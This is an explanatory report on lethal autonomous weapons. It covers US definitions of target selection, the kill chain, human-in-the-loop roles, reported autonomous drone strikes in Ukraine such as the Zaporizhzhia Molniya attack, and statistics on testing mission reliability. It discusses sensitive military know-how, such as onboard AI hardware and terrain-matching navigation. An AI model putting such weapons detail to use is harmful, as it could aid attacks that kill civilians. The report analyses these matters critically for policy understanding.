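# Human control of lethal autonomous weapons and the limits of autonomous missions

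## Autonomous weapons, the mission chain and the human's place in it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Sea mines have done this in a crude way for well over a century, and since about 1980 warships have carried guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically. The present dispute is mostly about newer weapons, above all drones, that use cameras and AI software to search an area and attack what they find. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 as "lethal autonomous weapon systems"; the popular name is killer robots. They still have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

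### What makes a weapon autonomous

Much of the debate borrows its terms from US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 text and binds only American forces. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition depends on which tasks people leave to the machine, not on whether the machine is intelligent, learns or moves, so a crude device can qualify and a very sophisticated one can fall outside it.

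The most important word is "select". The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defined target selection as the "determination" that someone or something is to be engaged, which is a decision. The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to recognition. The change may be only editorial, since *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news story, reported that the core of the policy had not changed. Still, recognising a truck as a rocket launcher and deciding that it should be destroyed are different tasks, and a machine could be good at one and bad at the other. The 2023 text also drops the word "human" before "operator", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person.

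A semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything except select targets. The operator must choose the individual target or what the Department of Defense calls a "specific target group". The software may search, track, identify potential targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which means steering the weapon over the last stretch to a chosen target. The 2012 directive left "specific target group" undefined. The 2023 glossary gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out general classes, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against the six tanks beside a certain bridge has selected the targets, but sending it against whichever tanks of that model it finds would leave the selection to the weapon.

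The distinction is less clear in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, the definition leaves unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the commander picked, because it sets no limit on how far a group may spread, or for how long, before it stops being that group.

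Homing missiles raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and detects one. The Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only targets the operator selected will be in the seeker's view at that moment. The classification thus depends on how people use the missile as well as on its design. If a crew fired the same missile blindly into a busy harbour, the seeker would select the target.

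A remotely piloted drone is actively controlled by someone who is not on board, so the term describes the person's location rather than the drone's autonomy. When the crew chooses each target and fires, the drone is no more autonomous than a crewed jet, though people often confuse remote control with autonomy. The same airframe becomes an autonomous weapon if it is given software that selects and attacks targets.

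Operator-supervised weapons select and engage targets by themselves while a person watches and can intervene. They are a subclass of autonomous weapons, although many summaries present them as a milder alternative. The definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed.

### The mission chain

Selecting and engaging a target are only part of an attack. The US military divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) records that "engage" and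 "assess" were added later. The six steps leave out the weapon's journey to the area, which is where a full mission chain starts.

A hypothetical but ordinary strike shows what each step must accomplish. The requirements come from the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint manual on targeting, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. In this example, the crew of an armed, remotely piloted aircraft has orders to look for mobile rocket launchers behind a front line.

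*Find.* The crew notices a long vehicle under netting. This is only a detection that deserves a closer look. Staff may move it to the next step, hand it to the slower process for planned targets, discard it, add it to the no-strike list, or keep looking if they are still unsure.

*Fix.* The crew points its sensors at the vehicle to identify it and pinpoint its location. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; its type; and, where possible, its intent. This step should also produce an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed.

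*Track.* The vehicle drives off, and the crew must keep it in view. If they lose it under trees, they have to repeat the fix and perhaps the find, because the truck that comes out on the far side may be a different one.

*Target.* In this step, people decide whether to strike. Staff check the vehicle against the commander's aims, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps. It recommends delegating approval authority to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the operators. Sometimes a commander delegates that authority to the aircrew, who must meet set criteria before releasing the weapon.

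In the *engage* step, the crew receives the order, confirms once more that the vehicle is hostile, and fires. The crew continues identification during the attack because a bus may pull up alongside the vehicle.

In the *assess* step, the crew checks whether the missile hit and whether the launcher is out of action. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second strike.

Real strikes are rarely so orderly. Staff work on several steps at once, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the find and fix steps almost simultaneously. The timing of a strike can still be informative. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts an American attempt to kill Saddam Hussein in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. A report placed him in a certain neighbourhood at about 2 p.m., commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and its bombs had hit by 3 p.m. About four fifths of the hour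 had therefore passed before the bomber turned towards the target. Hussein survived, and US forces captured him that December. Either the sighting was wrong or he had left in time, and more accurate bombs would not have killed him in either case.

The Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of the 2018 manual in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The revision envisages AI starting some steps under a human supervisor, whereas the 2018 procedure has a person start every action. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

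The legal check in the target step rests mainly on three rules set out in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and never at civilian property or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the strike off if it proves unlawful. For the launcher under the netting, distinction depends heavily on the fix. Judging proportionality requires facts that a picture of the launcher can't show, such as who lives next door and how much losing the launcher would matter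 to the enemy. The duty to take precautions continues for as long as anyone can still stop the missile.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the strike, watches it or can stop it after launch. The Congressional Research Service matches "in" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on" to supervised ones and "out" to fully autonomous ones.

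The match is rough. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person chose the target. After launch, however, that person is out of the loop, and it may be impossible to call the missile back. A weapon can also move between categories several times in one mission, as would a hypothetical attack drone that has automatic search and terminal guidance and meets radio jamming near the target. The table applies the three phrases to the other steps of the mission as well as the strike.

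| Step | What happens | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | An autopilot flies the route; the operator can recall the drone | On the loop |
| Find | Software scans the video and flags vehicles while the operator watches | On the loop |
| Fix | Software suggests "rocket launcher"; the operator confirms or rejects | In the loop |
| Track | Software keeps the camera on the vehicle | On the loop |
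| Target | The operator approves the strike | In the loop |
| Engage | Jamming cuts the link, and software steers the final dive | Out of the loop |
| Assess | The crew of another drone inspects the wreck | A person does the work |

A manufacturer that says a drone "has a human in the loop" may be describing only the fifth row. That row matters a great deal, but the operator's approval is only as reliable as the information produced by the steps in the earlier rows, and it cannot reflect anything that happens during the dive.

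The hardware also does not determine which phrase applies. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, able to step in while the drone runs the mission. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator in practice makes the final call on every engagement. If that is right, a weapon that could technically act alone is semi-autonomous in use because its users chose to run it that way. They could instead choose to let it act alone, perhaps just by changing settings and orders.

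### Mines, ship guns and radar hunters

Navies laid contact mines in large numbers during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. A mine carries out almost none of the mission chain. It does not search for or track ships, and contact with a hull takes the place of the find, fix, target and engage steps. After the minelayer sails away, no one is in or on the loop. The American definition, read literally, might cover mines, but the Department of Defense excludes them from the directive. At The Hague in 1907, states agreed to ban unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, which amounts to a time limit on an unsupervised weapon.

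The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, defends ships at close range with a radar and a rapid-firing cannon. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can order the gun to stop, which puts them on the loop, though an attack may leave them only seconds to act. The American directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack from its top-level review, provided that they select only objects, not people, as targets.

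Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, extends the same independence to the attack. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and destroys itself. The Harpy finds enemy radars by detecting their emissions. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the case is strong because its users choose an area and a class of target, while the munition selects which radar to hit. Air-defence radars suit this kind of weapon because they broadcast their own signature and few civilian objects resemble them.

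All three are autonomous, or nearly so, at the moment of attack. None of them needs modern AI, because people narrowed the task beforehand to a stretch of water, a missile closing on a ship or one kind of radio signal. The task is much less narrow for a drone that has to search a town for fighters. It has to find and identify targets that look like many other things, and track them as they move. If no one is to approve the strike, the judgments in the target step must also come from software or from orders given before launch.

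Calling a weapon autonomous therefore leaves open whether it performs its delegated tasks well. It also leaves open how much of the chain a machine can carry out reliably, in real conditions and against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and which decisions a person must make however well the machine performs.

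## How much of a mission weapons in use perform alone

Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and most attack drones still need a crew. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the crew at three to six people for one small drone hitting one target. A pilot flies the drone, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike.

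Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone. Such a drone would take a goal from its user, then plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. But later in the paper, when they urge the Pentagon to experiment faster, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Whether both can be true depends on what the weapons do at each step of the mission.

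### From launch to the final dive

Most drones still rely on a pilot with a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, but software can already fly a drone to an area. Some drones follow coordinates that someone entered before launch. A few of the newest Russian drones stay on course without GPS by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. In all these cases people choose the destination.

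People and software usually share the work of finding and identifying a target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Russian crews use the Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew chooses a target and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. ZALA also sells civilian software that flags objects in live video and calculates their locations, and CSIS infers that the company's military drones run the same software.

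Ukraine's equivalent on a larger scale is Delta, a battlefield-management system that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. It combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, runs AI analysis on live video, and helps units tell friend from foe and keep their drones out of each other's way. Delta is orchestration software, which combines sensor data, proposes or assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. Bondar and Mande expect such software to "eventually" make its own decisions, from detection to the choice of weapon. For now, they describe a commander making that decision.

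Recognition software on the drone works only at short range. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. The software greatly helps a tired pilot near the end of the flight, but a pilot or another system must first bring the drone close to the target.

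Terminal guidance, by contrast, has become routine. The best example is the Molniya, a Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood that originally cost about $300. The operator finds a target and locks on to it. Software then uses contrast and movement to follow that patch of the image, and corrects the flight path during the dive. If jamming cuts the link, the attack continues. The basic version does not classify what it is following, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus. According to CSIS, every mass-produced Molniya has this software as standard, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

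The main benefit of terminal guidance is that more drones hit their targets. It does little to shrink the crew, because the pilot still has to find the target and lock on, the engineer has to arm the drone, and the commander has to approve the strike.

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed. If one in five manually flown drones hit its target, for example, three or four in five would hit with autonomous navigation. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the estimate comes from wartime practice rather than a controlled trial, and some of the gain could come from better crews or easier targets. The estimate is also little evidence of how well software can choose targets, because a drone can accurately hit the wrong vehicle.

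Manufacturers claim much bigger numbers. Dozens of military units use an AI-guided drone made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Azhnyuk argues that a side with far superior capabilities can become "10,000 times more effective". That figure is a sales pitch and should not be compared with a hit rate.

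Outsiders often can't tell from footage of a strike whether a skilled pilot or terminal guidance steered the weapon, let alone whether software chose the target. ZALA has credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that software had controlled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage for CSIS thought the manoeuvres looked more like a person steering. But a Lancet operator described a feature that "takes over and does the job" in the last phase. Better evidence of independent target selection therefore comes from wreckage and from people who say they have used it.

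### The V2U and the meaning of "fully autonomous"

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar and Mande consider it the closest anyone has come to end-to-end autonomy.

Much of the evidence is physical. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could probably reach them at least some of the time. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They flew low using a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles. Investigators also report a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running AI, and YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that detects objects in images. CSIS concludes from this evidence that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

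It is reasonable to conclude that the later drones use software to pick their targets. A drone with a camera, a detection network and no way to receive instructions either flies to fixed coordinates or has software that picks the target, and it would be strange to install a detection network on a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates.

The combat incident that CSIS cites is less convincing. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as target selection by the group. But the drones Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. As CSIS acknowledges, the claim that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings is also an inference from photographs and observed flights.

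Even a V2U with no modem does not perform a whole mission alone. People decide where it will go, prepare the terrain data, train its neural network on certain kinds of object and launch it. The drone can't assess the result of its attack because the attack destroys it. Removing the link protects the drone from jamming, but it also leaves the crew without a picture to check what it hit.

*Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U "fully autonomous" immediately after saying that nobody has end-to-end autonomy. The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" means that no operator takes part between launch and impact, while "end-to-end" also includes planning the mission and deciding how to carry it out. CSIS's study of Russia makes a similar distinction, describing the result as "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy. Bondar and Mande do not explain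 this distinction, so a reader who remembers only the warning about Russia will have an exaggerated idea of what the drone can do. The difference hardly matters for the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because a V2U that selects and attacks a target without an operator meets it, however much planning people did beforehand.

### A test with ten drones in 2024

Ukraine may have used drones of this kind before Russia did. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a 2024 test. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, which relayed his account, the drones were to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets within a set radius.

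No one could watch the drones or intervene. Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, said they had no link to an operator and sent back no video. The Ukrainians learned the result by sending human-piloted drones to inspect the area afterwards, which found what Kokhanovskyy summarised as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

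If the account is accurate, people chose the place, the time and the search radius, and they decided that anything the software found there was a target. The software selected the particular soldiers and truck, and people did the assessment afterwards. Any legal check in the target step must have taken place before launch and could only have concerned the area as a whole. That might be defensible on a stretch of front line from which every civilian had fled, but not if one farmer had stayed behind, since by Kokhanovskyy's description the drones would kill "everything" they saw.

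The only source for the account is Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own. However, the result he describes is not especially flattering, since ten drones with orders to attack everything reportedly killed two soldiers and hit a truck. The count covers the whole batch, so two or three drones may have done all the damage while the others found nothing, or several may have hit the same truck. The piloted drones arrived later, on a very active part of the front, so they may even have found the victims of some other weapon.

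Summaries of Ukraine's rules differ too. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, this would ban the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units already use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage, which fits Ukrainian practice much better. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke mentioned talks with defence companies about loosening the rules. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, which Small Wars Journal reports still needs people for the last step.

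Small Wars Journal suggests that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, but an earlier case in Libya makes that doubtful. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, in 2020, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any particular Kargu-2 had selected its own target or killed anyone. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to choose the target. The matter remains unresolved, and the Libyan case is weak evidence for either side.

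### The Zaporizhzhia strike

There is more evidence about a Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The main account is Andrew Kramer's *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published that August. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

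The drone was a Molniya, but a different version from the one that needs an operator to lock on. Ukrainian officials had already noticed the new model. Three days before the strike, the Kyiv Post article *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported its appearance. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) attributes the claim of mass use to a Ukrainian commentator known as "Flash". Ukraine has since said that Russia's tests in the city began in May.

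| Finding about the strike | Who attests it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators sent the drone to a particular gas station | Ukrainian drone experts and military officials | Terrain images on the drone's computer, for following a programmed course |
| No operator was in contact with it | The Ukrainian forensic team and air-defence officials | No antennas on the drones; no radio signals from a group of about six |
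| It carried a Jetson Orin | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs | The photographs show modules from two other drones that failed to explode |
| Software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks | Ukrainian drone experts and military officials | Unencrypted code listing the kinds of object to attack |

Almost all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet in exile, notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the *Times* article. Nvidia's confirmation is independent but shows only that two similar drones contained a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is easy to buy through resellers. Bondar told the *Times* that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the code is arguably better proof. A computer like this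 can also be used for navigation or terminal guidance, and a drone without antennas might be flying to coordinates. A list of objects to recognise and attack would be hard to explain unless software was choosing among them. So far, only the Ukrainian side has described that list.

If the Ukrainian findings are right, people made most of the choices. They picked the gas station, trained the software to attack certain objects, and launched the drone with no means of calling it back. The software made a choice only in the last part of the flight, when it had to find something at the gas station that matched its training. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same weapon "a preprogrammed tool". Both descriptions are fair, since the software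 did choose what to strike, but only after people had decided where it would attack and what kinds of objects it would look for.

The drone never reached the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the three deaths was therefore a flight error. None of the accounts suggests that the software mistook a person for a propane tank or picked the wrong building.

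Targeting may have contributed. If the software had already locked on to the tanks and was steering straight towards them, it may not have accounted for the wall in between. The published evidence is inconclusive. A human pilot might have seen the wall and pulled up, or might have hit it too, as pilots of small drones often crash.

Even if the drone had flown perfectly, it could have harmed civilians, because its intended target was apparently a set of fuel tanks in a city. Local air-defence officials told the *Times* that Russia had been aiming its test drones at gas pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Better obstacle avoidance might have saved the three people by the wall but endangered others at the gas station. The case is good evidence that such drones can't yet fly reliably among buildings, but it shows very little about how well their software recognises targets.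 People made the most troubling decision in the case, which was to attack a gas station.

Bondar described the strike as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. CSIS's earlier study of Russia mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded. Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said its forces were trying them in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

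### American programmes and their setbacks

The United States has far more money for autonomous weapons than either Russia or Ukraine, but much less experience of using them in large numbers. In late 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to replace Replicator, an earlier effort to buy large numbers of drones. The group started with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for the 2027 fiscal year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress on April 29, 2026, that the department would "shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare", meaning a permanent headquarters under one of the existing joint commands.

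Bondar and Mande support the plan but doubt that buying drones will be enough. The Pentagon's main orchestration software, Maven Smart System, became a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS describes it as a tool for intelligence and targeting that was not built to plan missions, keep aircraft apart and direct thousands of drones at once. The Army, Navy and Air Force are each developing their own systems alongside it, and drone manufacturers supply software that controls only their own products. In May 2026 the Army was still bringing contractors together at Fort Carson, Colorado, to get their systems to exchange data, so it is a long way from handing a whole mission to software.

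Drones have also failed in tests at much simpler tasks than choosing a target. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat ran into the stalled one, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate Navy test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius flying drones in 2024, after they crashed and missed their targets.

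Failures in testing are normal, and engineers learn from them. Without the number of successful runs, we also can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents. But they happened while the boats were moving or under tow, before anyone had tried to use them to find an enemy.

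## Mission reliability: why reliable steps do not make a reliable mission

Testers have to define a successful mission before they can work out how often a weapon fails. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence equipment, describes one common measure as the probability that a system completes a prescribed mission of a given length without a major failure. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75 per cent chance of completing an 18-hour mission.

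A howitzer's reliability depends mostly on its machinery, because its crew chooses the target. An autonomous weapon also has to find the right target. Its mission reliability is the probability that, under stated conditions, it carries out the whole mission chain and does what its commander intended. The definition includes the conditions because a drone that succeeds nine times in ten over open fields might do much worse in a foggy town.

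### Two ways to fail

A mission can fail because the drone gets lost, finds no target or misses. It can also fail by ending in an unintended engagement, which is a strike on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's definition includes strikes that do unacceptable harm to bystanders. One mission can fail in both ways, as in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone missed its apparent target and killed three people.

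Designers can often reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. If a drone attacks only when its software assigns a very high probability that the target is a rocket launcher, it will hit fewer buses but let more launchers escape. A drone that never attacks would cause no unintended engagements, but it would be useless. Directive 3000.09 states that minimising failure does not mean achieving the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging ...". It calls for unintended engagements to be at "acceptable levels" but gives no number.

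A single figure for mission reliability therefore leaves out how much harm the failures cause. Two drones may both succeed on 90 per cent of missions, but one may crash into fields when it fails and the other may hit buses.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a weapon must complete all six steps of the kill chain, and each step works 95 per cent of the time regardless of how the others went. The chance that all six work is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 0.74. More than a quarter of missions would fail, even though each step fails only 5 per cent of the time.

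| Reliability of each step | Reliability of the six-step mission | Failed missions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 469 |
| 95% | 74% | 265 |
| 99% | 94% | 59 |
| 99.83% | 99% | 10 |

The last row is calculated backwards, from the reliability of the mission to that of each step. For a six-step mission to be 99 per cent reliable, each step needs a reliability of about 0.9983, the sixth root of 0.99. Adding the flight to the area as a seventh step lowers the mission's reliability. With seven steps at 95 per cent, it is about 70 per cent.

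The steps in a real mission differ in reliability, and the weakest one matters most. If five steps each work 99 per cent of the time and identification works 70 per cent of the time, the mission succeeds about 67 per cent of the time. Making the other five steps perfect would raise that only to 70 per cent. A manufacturer whose drones steer well but often misidentify targets would therefore gain little from better steering.

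### Where the multiplication misleads

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which is often false. Fog, for example, makes a vehicle harder to find, identify and track. If fog caused every failure, all six steps would fail on the same 5 per cent of missions and the other 95 per cent would succeed. If each step instead failed on a different 5 per cent, only 70 per cent would succeed. The true figure for six steps at 95 per cent must lie between these limits, so the 74 per cent obtained by assuming independence is close to the worst case. When bad conditions affect several steps together, multiplying the steps' success rates makes a single weapon look less reliable than it is.

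Shared causes of failure matter more when an army relies on many copies of the same weapon. Sending two drones after one target works well against independent failures, since two drones that each succeed 74 per cent of the time will both fail on only about 7 per cent of missions. But if their shared software can't recognise the target in snow, both will fail when it snows, as will every other drone in the batch.

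The simple model also leaves out later checks. An aircrew that checks whether a vehicle is hostile just before firing can correct an earlier mistake. If 5 per cent of identifications are wrong and a later check catches four out of five of those errors, the error rate falls to 1 per cent. But the check needs information that the earlier step lacked. Running the same picture through similar software again will probably produce the same mistake.

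Multiplying the steps' reliabilities is most misleading for unintended engagements, because a false identification need not make any later step fail. Once software has labelled a bus as a rocket launcher, the camera can track the bus, the missile can hit it, and the assessment may record one destroyed vehicle. Suppose the software makes this mistake on 20 missions in 1,000, and nobody catches it. If tracking and engagement each work 80 per cent of the time, the weapons hit about 13 buses; if each works 99 per cent of the time, they hit about 20. They also hit more real launchers, so mission reliability rises along with the number of passengers killed.

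### What a clean test record can prove

Ordinary failures happen often, so testers can measure their rate fairly quickly. Unintended engagements should be rare, and showing that an event is rare takes a great deal of testing.

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of an unintended engagement on each test mission. The chance of completing *n* missions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* missions without an unintended engagement, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such missions.

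This means that a weapon with a true error rate of one in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 trials without an error at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not follow that a weapon with 3,000 clean trials has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough.

This is a standard method, which engineers call zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to software that sorts things into two classes. Drug companies use the 3/*n* rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Modest reliability requirements take few trials to test. For example, a fuse that must work 90 per cent of the time needs only 29 trials without a failure.

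When the requirement is strict, even good weapons often fail the test. A weapon with a true error rate of one in 2,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. One with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance. A single error raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calculates test sizes for AI systems that limit both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of passing a bad one.

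At the $300 that a Molniya originally cost, a manufacturer could destroy a drone on each of three thousand test flights and spend less than $1 million on airframes. The 3/*n* rule also requires the trials to be representative of real missions and independent of one another, which is harder to achieve. Tests on a range without buses can't show how often a drone would mistake a bus for a launcher, and fifty flights past the same bus on the same afternoon count as far fewer than fifty independent trials.

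*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that existing test cases often do not match the conditions of real use. DOT&E warns against pooling and averaging data from different test events, and recommends more careful statistical methods for combining them. A thousand flights in a desert, a thousand in simulation and a thousand with last year's software provide some evidence, but they cannot be counted as 3,000 trials of the current drone in the current war.

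Even a proven rate of one unintended engagement per 1,000 launches might be too high. At the reported pace of Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, that rate would mean about two unintended engagements a month from that model alone.

### New software and a changing enemy

Test results describe the version of the software that was tested. The Department of Defense requires new tests after changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. It also requires evidence that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Both requirements make sense, but rapid reprogramming can make the old test results obsolete.

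Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, argue that cutting bureaucracy won't remove this problem. Armies have good reason to retrain a model on new data from the front, but testing one version can take longer than building the next, and small changes to the data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Wood and Hamilton want legal and operational advisers to work inside defence companies so that review happens during development. That would probably catch some problems earlier, but it would not reduce the number of trials needed to show that an error is rare.

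Old trial results usually remain useful after a drone is updated. A new battery monitor, for example, should not affect target recognition, and engineers can automatically rerun recorded scenes through new software. But they have to know which behaviour an update might have changed. If no old results could be used, a company that updated its drones every week would need 3,000 new trials a week to keep claiming fewer than one unintended engagement in 1,000.

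Old test results also lose value when the world changes, even if the software stays the same. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Seasons and new terrain cause it in any application, but in war the enemy also causes it on purpose. An army that learns that a certain netting hides its trucks from drones will put the netting on every truck. An error that happened once in 1,000 test missions could then become routine within weeks.

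### What driverless cars add

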